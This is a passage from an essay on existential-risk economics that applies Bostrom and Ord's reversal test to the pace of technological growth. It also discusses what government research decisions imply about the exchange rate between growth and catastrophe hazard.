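Half of Pew's respondents thought the pace of change was about right. In their 2006 paper *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check opinions like this. They were writing about whether to make people more intelligent, but the test applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that either an increase or a decrease would be bad must explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, they may be favouring what already exists, a habit known as status quo bias.

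The present pace of progress is unlikely to be exactly right, because it results from millions of separate decisions by companies, universities and governments, and hardly anyone who makes them considers the effect on the hazard rate. The pace has also changed over time. Cowen told Wiblin that America had often grown by 4% or more in past recoveries, compared with 2.7% in 2018. Someone who thinks today's growth rate is ideal should be able to say whether growth in those recoveries was too fast.

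Most economists who have studied parts of the question don't think the present pace is best. Jones and Summers find that society would gain from more research, while Beraja and Zorzi find that firms automate too quickly. Both results can be right, because one concerns how fast people invent things and the other how fast firms adopt them.

Even if the present pace were the safest, a small change in either direction would add very little risk. If state risk and transition risk each added 0.05 to cumulative risk at today's speed, and state risk fell in inverse proportion to speed while transition risk grew in proportion to it, going 10% faster would raise the total only from 0.1 to about 0.1005. Someone who strongly opposes both speeding up and slowing down therefore needs another reason.

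One such reason is the cost of changing pace. Universities would have to hire and train more scientists to go faster, or dismiss some to go slower. If every change has a cost, keeping the present pace can be better than going slightly faster or slower, even if another pace would have been better to start with. But the cost would have to be large to outweigh a lasting change in growth. With log utility and an r of 2%, an extra 0.01 percentage points of annual growth is worth about a quarter of a year's consumption (0.0001/0.02²). Moving a few thousand people into research would cost much less than that, so the cost could tip the balance only if extra danger cancelled nearly all of the gain.

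Defenders of the present pace can also argue that society has adapted to it. Schools train people for careers of a certain length, and courts and regulators have learned to deal with new products at about the rate they now appear. A similar argument is fairly strong for parts of the human body, which evolution has had a very long time to adjust, but it is weaker for the pace of progress. Institutions can adapt to a rate of change that people notice, but no process has adjusted the pace itself to balance growth against extinction, because a society that goes extinct from its own technology cannot try again at another speed.

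Some people would rather keep the present pace because any change might have unexpected effects. That is a good reason to be cautious about a sudden large change, but a less convincing reason to avoid a small one, because the present course also leads to untried technologies. A society whose output per person keeps growing by 2% a year will produce about seven times as much per person in a century, and nobody knows how dangerous it will be then.

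Bostrom and Ord suggested a second version of the test to separate a dislike of change from a belief about the best level. To apply it to growth, suppose an ageing workforce is about to reduce annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, and someone favours a reform of research funding that would bring it back to 2%. Years later the workforce recovers, and growth will rise to 2.1% unless the government repeals the reform. If that person wouldn't repeal it, they seem to think 2.1% is better than 2%, so they have a reason to want the reform now, even without the ageing workforce. If they would repeal it, they must really think 2% is better, and they should be able to say why.

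The test can't show whether society should go faster or slower. It also doesn't apply to someone who says they don't know, because they haven't claimed that both changes would be worse. Many people who told Pew that the pace was about right may have meant only that they saw no reason to complain.

### What decisions imply

People often say that even if a government has no explicit exchange rate between growth and risk, its research decisions imply one. Suppose a minister expects a programme to raise annual growth by 0.01 percentage points and the yearly hazard by 0.001 points. If she approves it, she must be willing to accept at least 0.1 points of hazard for each point of growth. If she rejects it, and has no other objection, her limit must be lower.

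But outsiders see only the decision, and she may have made it for other reasons. If the minister believes the programme has no effect on the hazard, she could approve it whatever her exchange rate. If she believes it makes civilization safer, she could approve it even if she cared only about survival. A single decision therefore rules out some combinations of beliefs and preferences, but it doesn't reveal either on its own.

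It is similarly hard to infer society's values from its spending. The world spends far more on research than on preventing existential catastrophes. This could be because people hardly care about survival, because each government hopes others will pay for safety, or because few officials think the danger is real.

The lack of an explicit rate does harm when officials judge similar cases differently. Suppose a government approves the programme above and rejects another that would add the same growth but only half as much hazard. Swapping the two decisions would have given it the same growth with 0.0005 points less hazard each year. An official with a written exchange rate would notice this. Separate ministries can easily make this mistake, because the one that funds biology may never compare its choices with those of the one that funds computing.

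A government doesn't need an exact figure to avoid such mistakes. Under common assumptions, the slopes range from 0.0012 points of hazard per point of growth, for a patient person with a relative risk aversion of 2, to 0.125, for an impatient person with log utility. People with any of these preferences can accept a policy that adds less hazard than the lower figure allows, and should reject one that adds more than the higher figure allows. Only policies in between require a choice about values. Someone who doesn't discount at all and expects a billion good years would need a limit below this range.

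The range spans about a factor of 100, and estimates of how a policy affects the hazard usually vary even more. For many programmes, officials couldn't tell which side of the range they were on. Studying the danger could then improve their decisions more than debating the exchange rate. But if two ministers agree that a new kind of virus research adds 0.02 points of hazard for each point of growth and still disagree about whether to fund it, more facts may not help them.

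Publishing a figure has a drawback too, because people may treat the limit as an allowance to use up. In Gan's scenario, companies that ran the highest permitted hazard every month for 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe. A published exchange rate could likewise encourage officials to approve every risky programme that just meets the standard, even when a safer version would bring nearly the same growth.

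People who will never decide how much a country spends on research or how quickly a company may release a dangerous technology can't be faulted for lacking an exchange rate between growth and risk, since none of their choices depends on it. But ministers, research funders and heads of AI companies take risks on behalf of people who have no say. They can at least state the range of risk they consider acceptable and the effect they expect their decision to have. Voters could then tell whether they disagree with the values or with the estimate of the danger.
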